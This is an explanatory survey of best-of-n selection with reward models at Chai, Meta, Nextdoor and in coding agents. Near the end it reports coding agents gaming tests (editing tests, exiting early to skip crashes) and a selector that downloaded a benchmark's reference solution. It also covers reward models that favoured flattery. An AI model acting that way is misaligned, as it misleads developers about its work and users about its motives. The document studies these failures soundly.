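Characters in the Chai app act as friends, mentors or fictional figures. *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (Irvine, Boubert and colleagues, 2023) describes a version of the app built on GPT-J, an open language model with 6 billion parameters. Chai had fine-tuned GPT-J on novels and other literature because ordinary dialogue data made its messages bland. The model wrote four candidates for each message, and a reward model chose the one the user saw. The smallest GPT-2 reward model had 124 million parameters, about a fiftieth as many as GPT-J.

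Chai's reward models do not learn from comparisons. They look at one message and the end of the conversation before it, and predict how the user will react. Irvine and colleagues concentrated on three labels:

- **Continuation:** a message is good if the user sends at least K more messages. K was 1 in early tests and 2 in later ones.
- **No retry:** a message is good unless the user presses the button that requests a different version.
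- **Combined:** a message is good only if it meets both conditions.

In this invented conversation, K is 2 and the user leaves after the fifth message.

| Chatbot message | User's reaction | Continuation | No retry | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Replies | Good | Good | Good |
| 2 | Requests another version, then replies | Good | Bad | Bad |
| 3 | Replies | Good | Good | Good |
| 4 | Replies | Bad | Good | Bad |
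| 5 | Leaves | Bad | Good | Bad |

The labels are noisy because users may leave for reasons unrelated to the conversation, but they cost nothing to collect. Chai Research reports that the app served over 70 million messages a day and that users requested another version of about 20% of them, or about 14 million retry signals a day. By contrast, WebGPT's contractors produced about 21,500 comparisons in total. Chai also tried training a separate reward model for each signal and adding up the scores, but this was no better than training one model on a joint label.

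### Live tests

Chai randomly assigned users to the chatbot with or without a reward model. In short tests of at least 12 hours, Chai measured conversation length. If a reward model beat the previous best on this measure, Chai normally ran a longer test with at least 10,000 new users in each group. This test measured day-30 retention, the share of new users who were active on the 30th day after their first conversation.

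A few very long conversations can distort an average. On one day in October 2022, half of Chai's conversations had ten or fewer messages, but 0.1% had more than 5,000, which alone added at least 5 messages to the average. A few heavy users could therefore determine the result of a test, so Irvine and colleagues averaged only conversations of up to 100 messages. With this cutoff, if a better chatbot extends a conversation from 90 messages to 110, the conversation drops out and the average falls.

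Results also varied from test to test as the app's users changed, so only comparisons within a test are reliable. In three tests, reward models of the smallest size, trained on the combined label, lengthened conversations by 16.8%, 28.0% and 36.9%.

### The label that won the short test

Irvine and colleagues compared the three labels in a single 30-day test. The table shows the change relative to the same chatbot without a reward model.

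| Label | Conversation length | Retry rate | Day-30 retention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continuation | +23.6% | −8.7% | +12.1% |
| No retry | +3.6% | −7.9% | +24.7% |
| Combined | +16.8% | −8.2% | +30.3% |

The continuation label lengthened conversations the most but raised retention the least. It also reduced retries slightly more than the label designed to reduce them. A company that looked only at conversation length and retries would have chosen it and missed more than half of the available gain in retention. Under Chai's usual rule, neither of the other labels would have reached the retention test if the continuation model had come first.

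The retention figures each have an uncertainty of about 4.5 points, so the combined label's lead over the no-retry label could be due to chance. The gap between the no-retry and continuation labels is about twice their combined uncertainty. All the gains are relative, so if 10% of new users stayed for 30 days without a reward model, a 30.3% gain would raise that share to about 13%.

A likely explanation is that people reply for many reasons. A question or a cliffhanger can draw a reply from someone who isn't enjoying the conversation, and a reward model trained on continuation will give both higher scores. A retry is a more direct judgment of the message. The three reward models scored the same kind of candidates from the same chatbot, so only the training label determined whether users got messages that prolonged one conversation or messages that brought them back.

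Chai also tried star ratings, which it requests for 5% of messages. A reward model that predicted whether a message would get at least three stars out of four lengthened conversations by 9.8%, and one that predicted at least two stars did about as well. A model that predicted four stars lengthened them by only 1.2%, less than the margin of error. Users gave four stars to 84% of the messages they rated, so Irvine and colleagues conclude that avoiding bad messages matters more than finding the best ones.

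With all three labels in the main test, the gain in retention grew roughly with the logarithm of the number of days. Irvine and colleagues take this to mean that users drop out exponentially and that the reward model lowers the rate. The pattern fits a power law better. If the share of users remaining after t days falls like t^−a, reducing a slightly produces a relative gain that grows roughly with log t. Under exponential decay, the relative gain would grow at least in proportion to t. A later Chai paper, *Blending Is All You Need* (2024), uses a power law to describe how engagement declines.

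### The price of a second

Jacobson and colleagues had to assume a price for delay in their simulations. Chai measured one by making some users wait longer on purpose. Irvine and colleagues report these effects on conversation length:

| Change | Effect |
|---|---|
| 8 candidates instead of 4 | +6.9% |
| 16 candidates instead of 4 | +13.6% |
| One more second of delay | −3.0% |
| Two more seconds of delay | −6.1% |

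Each doubling of n added nearly 7%, which is close to what a Gaussian model would predict. Under that model, the expected best score rises by 0.39 standard deviations from n = 4 to n = 8 and by 0.34 from n = 8 to n = 16.

If the effects of n and delay are additive, eight candidates lengthen conversations more than four do as long as the extra delay is under about 2.3 seconds. Generating the candidates in parallel should keep it well below that. But at 70 million messages a day, going from four candidates to eight means generating another 280 million candidates a day. Irvine and colleagues stayed at four as a compromise between quality, cost and delay. Chai could not test n = 32 or more because users would have had to wait too long.

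Chai's founder, William Beauchamp, told the podcast Latent Space that by early 2025 the company was generating 16 candidates per message. He praised a new inference engine that ran much faster than the company's previous one. He also said that best-of-n prevents Chai from showing answers word by word as they are generated. A chatbot that does this can take ten seconds to finish instead of four, because the user starts reading at once, and it can use the extra time to run a larger model.

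### More data or a larger reward model

Chai had enough data to train reward models on far more examples than most researchers can. Between 62,000 and 24 million examples, each tenfold increase added 11.4 percentage points to the gain in conversation length, and Irvine and colleagues saw no sign of leveling off. Aouad and colleagues also found roughly logarithmic growth with the amount of data, using a simulated judge.

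A tenfold increase in the reward model's parameters added only 5.0 points. The gain was 28.0% with 124 million parameters and 32.8% with 1.5 billion, and the largest model did no better than a model half its size. The comparison between model size and amount of data is approximate, because the tests were run at different times and used different labels. Still, more data is the better choice for a service like Chai because, unlike extra training examples, a larger reward model adds computation to every message.

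The reward model also worked with a chatbot it had not been trained for. Pygmalion, another fine-tuned version of GPT-J, lengthened conversations by 16.4% without the reward model. Adding the reward model to Chai's own chatbot lengthened them by 36.9%, and Pygmalion with the reward model reached 54.3%, about the sum of the two effects. A company can therefore improve its language model without immediately replacing the reward model.

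### An unfinished paper

The paper still has the letter X in place of several numbers, including the margin of error for 16 candidates, the gain from raising K from 1 to 2, and the amount of training data in many of the later tests. One table appears twice, and a reminder to add an explanation is still in the text. The most important results, including the gain from eight candidates and the effect of each label on retention, do have margins of error.

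The abstract should be more cautious about linking conversation length to retention. It describes an increase of up to 70% in conversation length that "translates to" a gain of more than 30% in retention. But the reward model that raised retention by 30.3% lengthened conversations by 16.8% in the same test. The comparison of labels also shows that longer conversations do not reliably bring higher retention.

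### Engagement as a reward

The case for optimizing engagement is that it relies on users' own judgment. People who want entertainment from a chatbot are better judges of it than hired annotators, and someone who returns after a month probably found the first conversations worthwhile. It is also harder to raise retention with a single trick than to raise the chance that a user replies.

A reward model trained on whether users continue a conversation learns to give low scores to whatever tends to come before a user leaves, including satisfying endings and polite goodbyes. Conversations can also end for reasons unrelated to the messages. Chai limited users of its free version to 70 messages a day, and many conversations stopped at exactly that length. Unless the company removed those conversations from the training data, their last messages were labeled as if they had made the user leave, when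 the limit was the cause.

A more serious problem is that engagement data do not separate enjoyment from dependence. A lonely user who can't stop talking to a character counts as a success on both conversation length and retention. Irvine and colleagues did not measure whether users felt better or thought their time well spent. Chai's later paper *Blending Is All You Need* warns that retention may not match what is of true interest, but then moves even closer to measuring time by defining engagement as the average time spent per visiting user. Chai also has a financial interest in engagement. Its *Applied Research* names "monetization and engagement" as the metrics that better AI improves, and users who want more than the free messages have to pay.

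As an example of a superficial improvement, Beauchamp told Latent Space that he could make any language model 20% funnier by training it to swear, because users find swearing funny. He still prefers to rely on user feedback and make that feedback more robust, since any other test is a less direct measure of what users want.

Best-of-n at least limits the damage, since choosing among four candidates can make a manipulative message at most four times as common. Reinforcement learning on the same reward has no such limit, and Meta found this combination unsafe. Nie, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *CharacterFlywheel*, describe 15 versions of a model behind the AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Meta trained reward models to predict reactions such as a thumbs-up or a reply within ten minutes, and found several ways in which they misjudged messages:

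- Users often gave no thumbs-up to a useful clarifying question but rewarded the final answer, so the reward model preferred long answers to questions.
- They often gave a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, where pleasantries are common, so the reward model learned to favor flattery.
- Some uses, such as romantic role-play, had a different share of positive reactions from others, so the reward model could score the topic instead of the message.

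Version 12 was over-optimized. By reward model scores, it beat the previous version in 70.7% of comparisons on user conversations, but in only 43.7% on internal ones. In the live test, engagement among active users fell by 2.9%. Emoji use had also jumped. Meta now aims for a reward model win rate of about 60% and treats anything above 65% as a warning.

That threshold would make no sense for best-of-n, where even choosing the better of two responses wins 67% of comparisons by the reward model's scores. A trained model can reach the same win rate by changing its answers in ways that selection cannot. Meta's main reward comes from annotators' comparisons. It still uses predictions of replies and thumbs-up, but only as additional scores for choosing training examples from several candidates. Nie and colleagues also optimize for engagement, so their results show that these signals are easy to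 exploit but don't show that engagement is good for users.

Retention was a better target than conversation length for Chai, but it is at best a partial measure of how well the app serves users. A company that selects responses for retention also needs evidence from outside the app, such as surveys of heavy users and of people who have quit.

### Nextdoor's subject lines

Nextdoor emails its users single posts from their neighborhood that may interest them. The subject line used to be the first few words of the post, which are uninformative when the post starts with "Hi neighbors". *Large Language Models for Social Networks* (Zeng, Huang and colleagues, 2024) reports that people used Nextdoor less often when ChatGPT wrote the subject lines instead. The table compares three methods with the old subject lines.

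| Method | Change in user sessions |
|---|---|
| ChatGPT writes a new line | −6.5% |
| ChatGPT extracts the most appealing part of the post | −2.8% |
| A reward model chooses between ChatGPT's extract and the old line | +1% |

The reward model learned from earlier live tests. For each post, one group of users received the old subject line and another received ChatGPT's, and the line with the higher click rate won. ChatGPT's line won in about 40% of some 50,000 training examples, so choosing the better line for each post could improve on always using the old one.

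Nextdoor fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on these results to answer whether a subject line is engaging, and used the probability of "Yes" as the score. The model's accuracy was 66.85%. If the old line also won 60% of the test cases, always picking it would have been 60% accurate. A fairly weak reward model was enough because Nextdoor could always fall back on the old line.

Nextdoor's first paper on the system, *Let AI Entertain You* (2023), calls the method rejection sampling. As Zeng and colleagues describe it, the method is best-of-2 with only one candidate from a language model. The best-of-n formulas for win rate and KL divergence do not apply, because they assume all candidates come from the same source.

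Nextdoor deployed the system for nearly 85 million users. Besides the 1% rise in sessions, weekly active users rose by 0.4% and advertising revenue by 1%. Zeng and colleagues give no margins of error for these gains. Clicks are as imperfect a target as replies, since a misleading subject line can also attract clicks. Extracting words from the post reduces this risk, and Nextdoor chose extraction partly to keep ChatGPT from inventing things.

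### Cost and drift at Nextdoor

Best-of-n is easier to run for Nextdoor's emails than for Chai's conversations because nobody is waiting for a subject line, so a few seconds of delay do not matter. Nextdoor also stores and reuses the models' results, which greatly reduces the number of requests it sends to OpenAI. Chai can't do this easily because nearly every conversation is different.

User tastes change, so Nextdoor checks the reward model every day. One small group of users receives the old subject lines and another receives ChatGPT's, without selection by the reward model. If the reward model's accuracy in predicting the winners drops by 10%, Nextdoor retrains it on the new data. Nextdoor needs these groups because ordinary emails show only how the selected line performed, not whether a rejected line would have done better. The drawback is that some users receive worse subject lines.

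Chai's data has the same gap, since its users see only one of the four candidates unless they request another version. Meta's experience suggests that regular retraining matters there too. When Nie and colleagues at Meta tested reward models on comparisons from later months, accuracy was often 50% to 60%, but it recovered once they added the new data to training.

Nextdoor also tried ChatGPT without a reward model for push notifications and invitations. In one test, three kinds of generated notification had open rates 5.9% to 13.7% below that of the existing text. Rewriting a paragraph of the invitation email with ChatGPT and human editors did not persuade more people to join. These results, which Zeng and colleagues call early, do not show whether selection would have helped, but they are further evidence that text from a general-purpose model may perform worse than text chosen by a simple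 rule when users' reactions don't guide the model's output.

### What companies have published since

Detailed accounts of using reward models to choose answers in live products are still rare. Meta's recent paper is unusually detailed, but it describes selection during training, and users receive a single answer from the trained model. Beauchamp confirmed that Chai still selected among candidates in 2025 but gave no new retention figures. An undated Chai Research page also still lists rejection sampling among the company's techniques.

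Short public descriptions can be misleading. Nextdoor (2024) wrote on its business blog that it had "fine-tuned ChatGPT" to generate subject lines. According to Zeng and colleagues, only the reward model was fine-tuned, not the ChatGPT model that wrote the lines. The blog post also does not mention best-of-n.

Neither company's paper gives absolute figures for retention or sessions, or the cost of selection per message or email. Irvine and colleagues also don't report how long users normally waited for a message, so outsiders can't calculate whether eight candidates would have been worthwhile. Chai released its models and the anonymized conversations used to train its reward models. Other researchers can use them to train and compare reward models, but they would need an app with thousands of new users to repeat the retention tests.

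## Coding agents: several attempts, one submitted

Chai and Nextdoor could tell whether they had selected well only after users reacted, but software developers can run the candidates before choosing one. Coding agents are language models that read files, run commands and edit code in a loop until they mark the task as finished. In best-of-n for agents, each candidate is a whole attempt at the task, and the user receives the code changes, called a patch, from only one attempt.

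A coding attempt uses far more tokens than a chat message. When Anthropic tested an updated Claude 3.5 Sonnet on software repairs, one attempt took 12 steps and some took more than 100. In *On Turn-Level Best-of-N Sampling for Scaling LLM Agents*, Bhandari, Gupta and colleagues (2026) measured averages of 50,000 and 72,000 generated tokens per attempt for two agents, at least 100 times as many as the 500-token answers in the Llama 3 example. Parallel attempts also need separate copies of the project, or they would overwrite each other's work. Bhandari and colleagues doubt that this is practical for agents that work directly on a user's computer, because the user has only one computer.

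### Anthropic's scores with and without selection

SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 real bugs and feature requests from open-source projects. An agent receives the description and the project's code, and hidden tests decide whether its patch is correct. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude 4*, from 2025, gives two scores for each model. The higher one comes from this procedure:

1. Run several attempts in parallel.
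2. Discard patches that break the project's visible regression tests, which check that existing features still work.
3. Use an internal scoring model to choose among the rest.

Anthropic used the same procedure for Claude Sonnet 4.5 later that year.

| Model | Without selection | With selection | Reduction in failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 72.5% | 79.4% | 25% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 72.7% | 80.2% | 27% |
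| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 77.2% | 82.0% | 21% |

Neither announcement gives the number of attempts, describes how the scoring model was trained, or separates the effects of steps 2 and 3. Outsiders therefore can't calculate how much computation the extra points took or how close the selection came to perfect.

The benchmark has since lost its value as a measure. According to Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified*, OpenAI concluded this in February 2026 because models had seen some of the problems in training and many of the tests OpenAI audited rejected correct solutions. Comparing one model with and without selection avoids some of this trouble, but a scoring model might recognize the real fixes unusually easily if it had seen them in training.

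### R2E-Gym: tests and a scoring model together

*R2E-Gym* (Jain, Singh and colleagues, 2025) reports the kind of detail that Anthropic left out. Its agent, a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model fine-tuned on 3,321 successful attempts by Claude 3.5 Sonnet, made 26 attempts at each problem in SWE-bench Verified.

To rank the attempts, they fine-tuned a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model on examples of correct and incorrect attempts. It reads the task, the agent's reasoning, commands and results, and the final patch, then answers YES or NO to whether the attempt is correct. The score is

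P(YES) / (P(YES) + P(NO)).

Like Chai's reward models, this one learns from a label on each example instead of from comparisons. *Training Software Engineering Agents and Verifiers with SWE-Gym* (2024) describes an earlier scoring model trained on 2,636 attempts, half of them successful.

Jain and colleagues also trained an agent to write new tests for each bug. A patch's test score is the number of new tests it passes, or zero if another candidate does better on the project's existing tests. The table shows how well each way of choosing among the 26 attempts worked.

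| Selection | Problems solved | Share of the possible gain |
|---|---|---|
| None (one attempt) | 34.4% | 0% |
| Scoring model | 42.8% | 28% |
| Existing and new tests | 43.7% | 31% |
| Scoring model and existing tests | 47.4% | 43% |
| Scoring model, existing and new tests | 51.0% | 55% |
| Oracle selection | 64.4% | 100% |

With either the scoring model or the tests alone, results leveled off quickly as n grew. The full combination kept improving, from 49.4% with 16 attempts to 51.0% with 26. The fourth row is the closest to Anthropic's procedure, and it shows the existing tests adding four to five points to the scoring model's result alone.

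Tests and scoring models fail in different ways. For most problems, fewer than a fifth of the new tests distinguished the top-ranked correct patches from the incorrect ones, so many candidates tied. On a few problems, up to 10% of the tests were "toxic", meaning they passed wrong patches and failed correct ones. The scoring model rarely produces ties, but the agent's own commentary can distort its scores. When it wrongly approved one failed attempt, the passages it attended to most included the agent's claim that the fix worked.

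Jain and colleagues also trained a version of the scoring model that saw only the patch, and best-of-26 fell from 42.8% to 37.6%. They take this as evidence that the scoring model relies heavily on the agent's commentary. But removing only the agent's thoughts lowered the result only to 41.4%, so most of the useful information was probably in the commands and their output, which are legitimate evidence.

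The combined rule keeps only the attempts that the scoring model ranks highest, removes those that do worse on existing tests, and adds the score to the number of new tests passed. Since the score lies between 0 and 1, it mainly breaks ties between patches that pass equally many tests. Here is an invented example in which the rule keeps the four highest-scoring attempts:

| Attempt | Breaks existing tests | New tests passed | Score |
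|---|---|---|---|
| A | No | 7 | 0.35 |
| B | No | 7 | 0.81 |
| C | Yes | 9 | 0.90 |
| D | No | 8 | 0.10 |
| E | No | 5 | 0.85 |

Choosing by the scoring model alone would select C, which breaks something that used to work. Choosing by tests alone would select D, and Anthropic's procedure would select E. The combined rule eliminates D for its low score and C for the tests it breaks, then selects B, whose total of 7.81 is higher than A's 7.35. Limiting the choice to high-scoring attempts raised the result from 49.8% to 51.0%, probably because it reduced the harm from toxic tests.

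Improving the tests can also raise the share of solved problems more efficiently than adding attempts. In one comparison, going from 16 attempts to 21 raised the share from 47.6% to 48.4%, while five more runs of the test-writing agent raised it to 49.3%. CodeMonkeys, a system from the Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab, uses a first set of tests to narrow the candidates to three, then writes more tests for the hardest decision, which is choosing among those three. Running the whole system on SWE-bench Verified cost about $2,300, or $4.60 per problem.

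### Newer scoring models

The scoring model in *SWE-World* (2026) predicts a test report for each attempt without executing any code. Using it to choose among eight attempts raised the share of solved problems from 55.0% to 68.2%. With the R2E-Gym scoring model, the share reached 59.4% on the same attempts and stopped rising after about five attempts.

Part of that difference may arise because the R2E-Gym model was scoring attempts by an unfamiliar agent. *Before the Rollout Ends* (2026) reports a similar pattern for *SWE-RM* (2025), a scoring model trained mainly on attempts by Qwen 3 Coder. SWE-RM trailed the 2026 paper's own method by 3.8 points when scoring attempts by another Qwen model and by 6.0 points when scoring attempts by Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra.

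General-purpose models need no such training, but they often give two attempts the same grade. In *LLM-as-a-Verifier*, Kwok, Li and colleagues (2026) found ties in 27% of comparisons on command-line tasks. They replaced the single grade with an average over 20 possible grades, weighted by the probability the model gives each one. This raised the share of pairs ranked correctly from 73.1% to 77.5%.

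A better ranking of pairs doesn't guarantee much benefit from selection. *SWE-VERIFIER* (2026) applied this method to three attempts per problem on SWE-bench Verified:

| Agent | One attempt | Best of three | Cost relative to one attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 75.5% | 75.9% | 3.5 times |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 72.6% | 74.3% | 4.2 times |

The MiniMax gain is smaller than the variation between runs, although oracle selection would have reached 82.2%. The same agent solved 77.2% at 1.09 times the cost when a small trained model checked about 3% of the steps within a single attempt. Correcting an attempt while it runs can therefore be a better use of computation than starting two more.

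As with mathematics problems, selecting with a poor judge can lower the success rate. In *SkillTV-Bench* (2026), the best judge raised success from 22.9% with one attempt to 45.5% with ten, but using GPT-5.2 as the judge did slightly worse than no selection. The experiment covered only 14 tasks, so smaller differences between judges mean little.

Agents seem well suited to early rejection. *Before the Rollout Ends* scores unfinished attempts. With eight attempts per problem, it solved 67.6% of problems and used 64.8% fewer tokens than finishing every attempt. Even when it stopped and scored every attempt after 20 steps, its selection was 1.4 points better than that of the best method that used complete attempts. The paper's explanation is that agents often correct small errors but rarely abandon a wrong theory of what caused the bug.

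### The limit on what tests can do

Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, derives a formula for software that chooses at random among the patches its tests accept. Suppose the agent solves a task with probability p, and the tests accept a correct patch with probability t and a wrong one with probability f. A patch then passes with probability s = tp + f(1−p), and the chance of submitting a correct one is

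(tp/s) · (1 − (1−s)ⁿ).

The second factor is the chance that at least one patch passes. It approaches 1 as n grows. The first factor is the share of accepted patches that are correct, and no number of attempts can raise it. For p = 30%, t = 90% and f = 20%, the results are:

| Attempts | Selection by tests | Oracle selection |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 27% | 30% |
| 4 | 58% | 76% |
| 16 | 66% | 99.7% |

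With one attempt, filtering by tests lowers the success rate, because the tests sometimes reject a correct patch and leave nothing to submit. Iyengar found the same effect in the R2E-Gym data, using a scoring model with a fixed threshold instead of tests. Filtering single attempts lowered success from 32.5% to 25.1%. A product can avoid this loss by submitting the best rejected patch when nothing passes.

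Upgrading the agent can change the tests' error rate too. On HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, the original tests accepted 1.5% of the wrong programs written by Vicuna-7B, an early open model, but 31% of those written by GPT-4o. Stronger models make subtler mistakes, so a developer who switches to a stronger agent should measure f again.

### Attempts that game their tests

An agent can also pass tests without doing the task, for example by editing the tests or detecting how they check the result. Selection by visible tests then counts the cheat as a success, and each extra attempt is another chance to cheat. *SpecBench* (2026) measures this behavior in agents that build whole programs by comparing their results on visible and hidden tests.

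Bhandari and colleagues measured gaming under selection, but they selected individual steps. At each step, the agent proposed four or eight actions, and a stronger model chose one to carry out. With four proposals, success on 89 command-line tasks rose from 73.3% to 77.9% for one agent and from 47.5% to 52.8% for another. Selecting steps doesn't require several copies of the user's computer, but it took 3.6 to 5.7 times as many tokens.

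An AI judge with access to the tests and reference solutions then examined all 2,300 passing attempts. It flagged as gaming 4 of the 430 attempts without selection (0.9%) and 13 of the 1,870 with it (0.7%), so there is no sign that selection made gaming more common. In three of the flagged attempts, the agent made a program exit early to skip a crash, and the task's memory check did not detect this.

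In one case, the selecting model itself chose the shortcut. The task was ambiguous, and the model picked an action that searched GitHub for the benchmark's code, then actions that downloaded the code and read the reference solution. Its instructions were to favor genuine progress, but it evidently treated finding the answer as progress.

These rates may not carry over to selecting whole attempts. Without selection, 4 of 712 attempts passed by gaming the tests. If such attempts were equally likely on every task, a pool of 16 would contain at least one 8.6% of the time, and a selector that always preferred them would submit one that often. But they cluster in a few tasks with exploitable tests, so a developer could see a low average rate and still have a serious problem on those tasks.

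One defense is to check finished attempts against the task's written requirements. *Agent-as-a-Verifier* (2026) breaks an attempt's claims into separate checks, runs them and keeps the evidence. In its case study, the benchmark had accepted a patch that violated a condition stated in the task, and the system produced a runnable example of the failure. This approach adds work because the system has to investigate every candidate.

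### Products: a recommendation or a choice

Cursor, a code editor with built-in agents, offers best-of-n directly to users. According to a 2026 talk published by AI Engineer, the feature gives several models the same prompt, and each works in its own copy of the project. The user then compares the results and, for a website, can preview the competing designs. A reply in the forum thread *What's the point of multiple agents?* also describes the user making the choice.

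Cursor 2.2 added an automatic judge. After all the agents finish, Cursor evaluates their solutions, recommends one, and explains the choice in a comment. The announcement refers to a "judge" agent and doesn't describe a reward model. In Cursor 3, the best-of-n command initially worked only in the older editor interface, according to a forum reply.

Bernstein, a program that coordinates coding agents, runs several attempts at a task in separate copies and has a judge choose between them. The user sets the number of attempts, and the software keeps the winner and deletes the other copies. Bernstein's *Best-of-N delegation* recommends this for ambiguous tasks, where retrying one at a time can repeat the same wrong assumption.

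Anthropic describes its selection procedure only as a way to get benchmark scores. *Claude's extended thinking* (2025) reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 84.8% on a set of difficult science questions with a learned scoring model and the equivalent of 256 samples, but Anthropic said that parallel sampling wasn't available to users of the released model. The announcements for Claude 4 and Sonnet 4.5 don't list selection as a feature of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent.

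Cost can lead a company to leave selection out. In 2025, Augment Code tried majority voting among attempts but went no further because the extra expense was unrealistic for everyday use, according to its *#1 open-source agent on SWE-Bench Verified by combining Claude 3.7 and O1*. The company turned instead to reinforcement learning to make single attempts faster and cheaper.
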